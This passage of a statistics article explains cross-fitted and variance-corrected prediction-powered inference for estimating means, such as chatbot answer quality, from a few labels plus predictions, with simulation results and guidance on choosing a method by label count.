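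If the four graded answers are the nearest neighbours of 40%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the collection, the average prediction is 0.4 + 0.3 = 70%. Because the predictor makes no errors on the labelled items, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. But the estimate is a weighted average of four grades, with weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so its standard error is √(0.25 × 0.30), or 27 points. This is slightly worse than the 25 points for the plain average of four grades.

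Testing the predictor on grades it has not used reveals the problem. Suppose the company splits the graded answers into two pairs and predicts each grade from the nearest answer in the other pair. The predictions might be 0, 1, 0 and 1, with errors of 1, −1, 0 and 0. The mean squared error is then 0.5, twice the variance of the grades, so the predictor is less accurate than predicting the mean grade for every answer.

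### Cross-fitting step by step

Cross-prediction, which Zrnic and Candès published in 2024, applies this idea to PPI. As Lee and Kim describe it, it works as follows for a mean:

1. Divide the labelled items at random into K equal folds, usually five or ten.
2. For each fold, train a predictor on the labels in all the other folds.
3. Use that predictor on the items in the held-out fold, and record the errors.
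4. Predict the outcome of every unlabelled item with the average of the K predictors.
5. Add the average error from step 3 to the average prediction from step 4.

The variance estimate is the variance of the predictions divided by the number of unlabelled items, plus the variance of the held-out errors divided by n. In step 4, the analyst can use a single predictor trained on all the labels instead of averaging the K predictors. Averaging makes the estimate exactly unbiased. Each predictor then has the same weight in the average prediction as in the correction, so its bias cancels in expectation.

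In *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, Lee and Kim prove that the cross-fitted estimator reaches the efficiency bound under random labelling if the mean squared distance between the trained predictor and the conditional mean μ shrinks to zero. The distance can shrink at any rate, because with a known π a poor predictor adds variance but no bias. The proof by Zrnic and Candès instead assumes that the trained predictors become stable as the sample grows. Stability is enough for a valid interval, but doesn't determine whether the estimator reaches the bound.

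Fitting a linear correction to the held-out predictions weakens the requirement further. Lee and Kim show in their paper on MEC that a + b × prediction then only needs to approach μ for some a and b. So the estimator can still reach the bound when the predictor learns the right pattern but shrinks it too strongly towards the average. As in RePPI, the fitted slope also protects against a predictor that learned nothing.

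### Training once and correcting the interval

Cross-fitting trains each predictor on only part of the labels. Lee and Kim propose training one predictor on all of them and correcting the variance formula. This suits methods whose predictions are weighted sums of the labels, such as kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth curve. The estimate is then also a weighted sum of the labels, Σ cⱼYⱼ, and label noise with variance σ² contributes σ² Σ cⱼ² to its variance.

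In the example with four grades, the weights are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their squares sum to the 0.30 used above. To estimate σ², the method divides the sum of squared errors on the labelled items by n minus the effective number of fitted parameters. The nearest-neighbour predictor has four effective parameters, one for each label, so the divisor is zero and σ² can't be estimated. The correction therefore requires a smoother predictor. It also needs a new formula for each type of model, whereas cross-fitting works with any model.

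Lee and Kim compared the methods in simulations with one feature, normal noise with variance 1 and 10,000 repetitions per setting. One relation between feature and outcome was a wave with extra bumps, and the other was a gentle slope with several sharp bumps. The table shows results for 500 items in total. The plain and corrected single-fit methods give the same estimate and differ only in their intervals.

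| Relation | Labels | Typical error: labels alone | Single fit | Cross-fit | Coverage of 95% intervals: single fit, plain | Single fit, corrected | Cross-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 50 | 0.581 | 0.552 | 0.562 | 57.9% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Wave | 200 | 0.294 | 0.206 | 0.214 | 93.1% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| Slope with bumps | 50 | 0.230 | 0.520 | 0.511 | 41.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| Slope with bumps | 250 | 0.102 | 0.094 | 0.102 | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.9% |

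With 50 labels, the plain method's intervals missed the true mean about half the time. For the slope with bumps, its intervals were 39% narrower than those from the labels alone, although its typical error was more than twice as large. Both remedies raised coverage above 90%, and close to 95% with more labels.

Lee and Kim conclude that the two remedies consistently outperform the labels alone in all their scenarios, but their results for the slope with bumps contradict this. Both remedies had larger errors than the labelled mean with 50, 100 and 150 labels. The single-fit version had smaller errors from 200 labels, while the cross-fitted version did not match the labelled mean until 250. The remedies make the interval valid, but they don't correct a badly trained predictor's inaccuracy.

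The feature contained enough information to reduce the error. It explained about 60% of the outcome's variance in the slope setting and about 94% in the wave setting. With 50 labels, a predictor equal to μ would have reduced the typical error from 0.230 to 0.153 for the slope and from 0.581 to 0.232 for the wave.

They also analysed the computed heating needs of 768 building designs, which average 22.3. They kept 115 labels, hid the other 653 and trained the predictor on eight features, such as surface area and height. In one random split, the labelled mean was close to the full average, and all the methods gave similar estimates. In another, the labelled mean was noticeably off, and the three prediction-based estimates were closer to the full average. In both splits, the prediction-based intervals were narrower than those from the labels alone, and the plain method's were the narrowest.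 The simulations are better evidence of how often the intervals would contain the true average, because two splits chosen as illustrations can't show this.

The MEC paper has a harder simulation, with ten features, five of them relevant, and so much noise that even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the outcome. With 100 labels and 1,000 unlabelled items, cross-fitted intervals were wider than those from the labels alone for two of the four learning methods, kernel ridge regression and nearest neighbours. Lee and Kim found that adding the linear correction made the intervals narrower than cross-fitting alone while keeping coverage near 95%.

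### Which method for how many labels

If a score already exists, one can ignore it, use it as it is, or fit a linear correction. Using it as it is avoids the error from estimating a correction, but loses precision if the score's scale is wrong. Let b be the true regression slope of the outcome on the score, so the scale is right when b = 1. With an unlimited pool, using the score as it is adds r²(1 − b)²/b² to the relative variance. For normal data, fitting a least-squares slope adds (1 − r²)/(n − 3). Comparing these two terms gives the ranges in the second row.

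| | 20 labels | 50 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone beat a linear correction if the correlation is below | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| With a correlation of 0.7, the score as it is beats a linear correction if b is between | 0.80 and 1.33 | 0.87 and 1.17 | 0.93 and 1.08 |

With 20 labels, an analyst should therefore leave a score unchanged if earlier data show that its scale is about right. If its scale is unknown and its correlation is likely to be 0.5 or more, a least-squares correction is better. With 50 labels, a linear correction is a sensible default for any score with a correlation above about 0.2, unless the outcome is rare. With 200 labels, fitting the slope adds negligible error. Isotonic calibration and other curves need more labels than a line.

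Training a new predictor makes sense only if its held-out predictions correlate better with the outcome than the existing score does. In the wave simulation, Lee and Kim also tried a fixed rule that contained only the main wave, whose correlation with the outcome was about 0.8. With 50 labels, the fixed rule's typical error was 0.382, and the cross-fitted predictor's was 0.562. With 100 labels, the two were nearly equal, at 0.288 and 0.302, and from 150 labels the trained predictor was better. The simulation had only one feature, so a predictor trained on the text of chatbot answers would probably need many more labels to outperform a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome.
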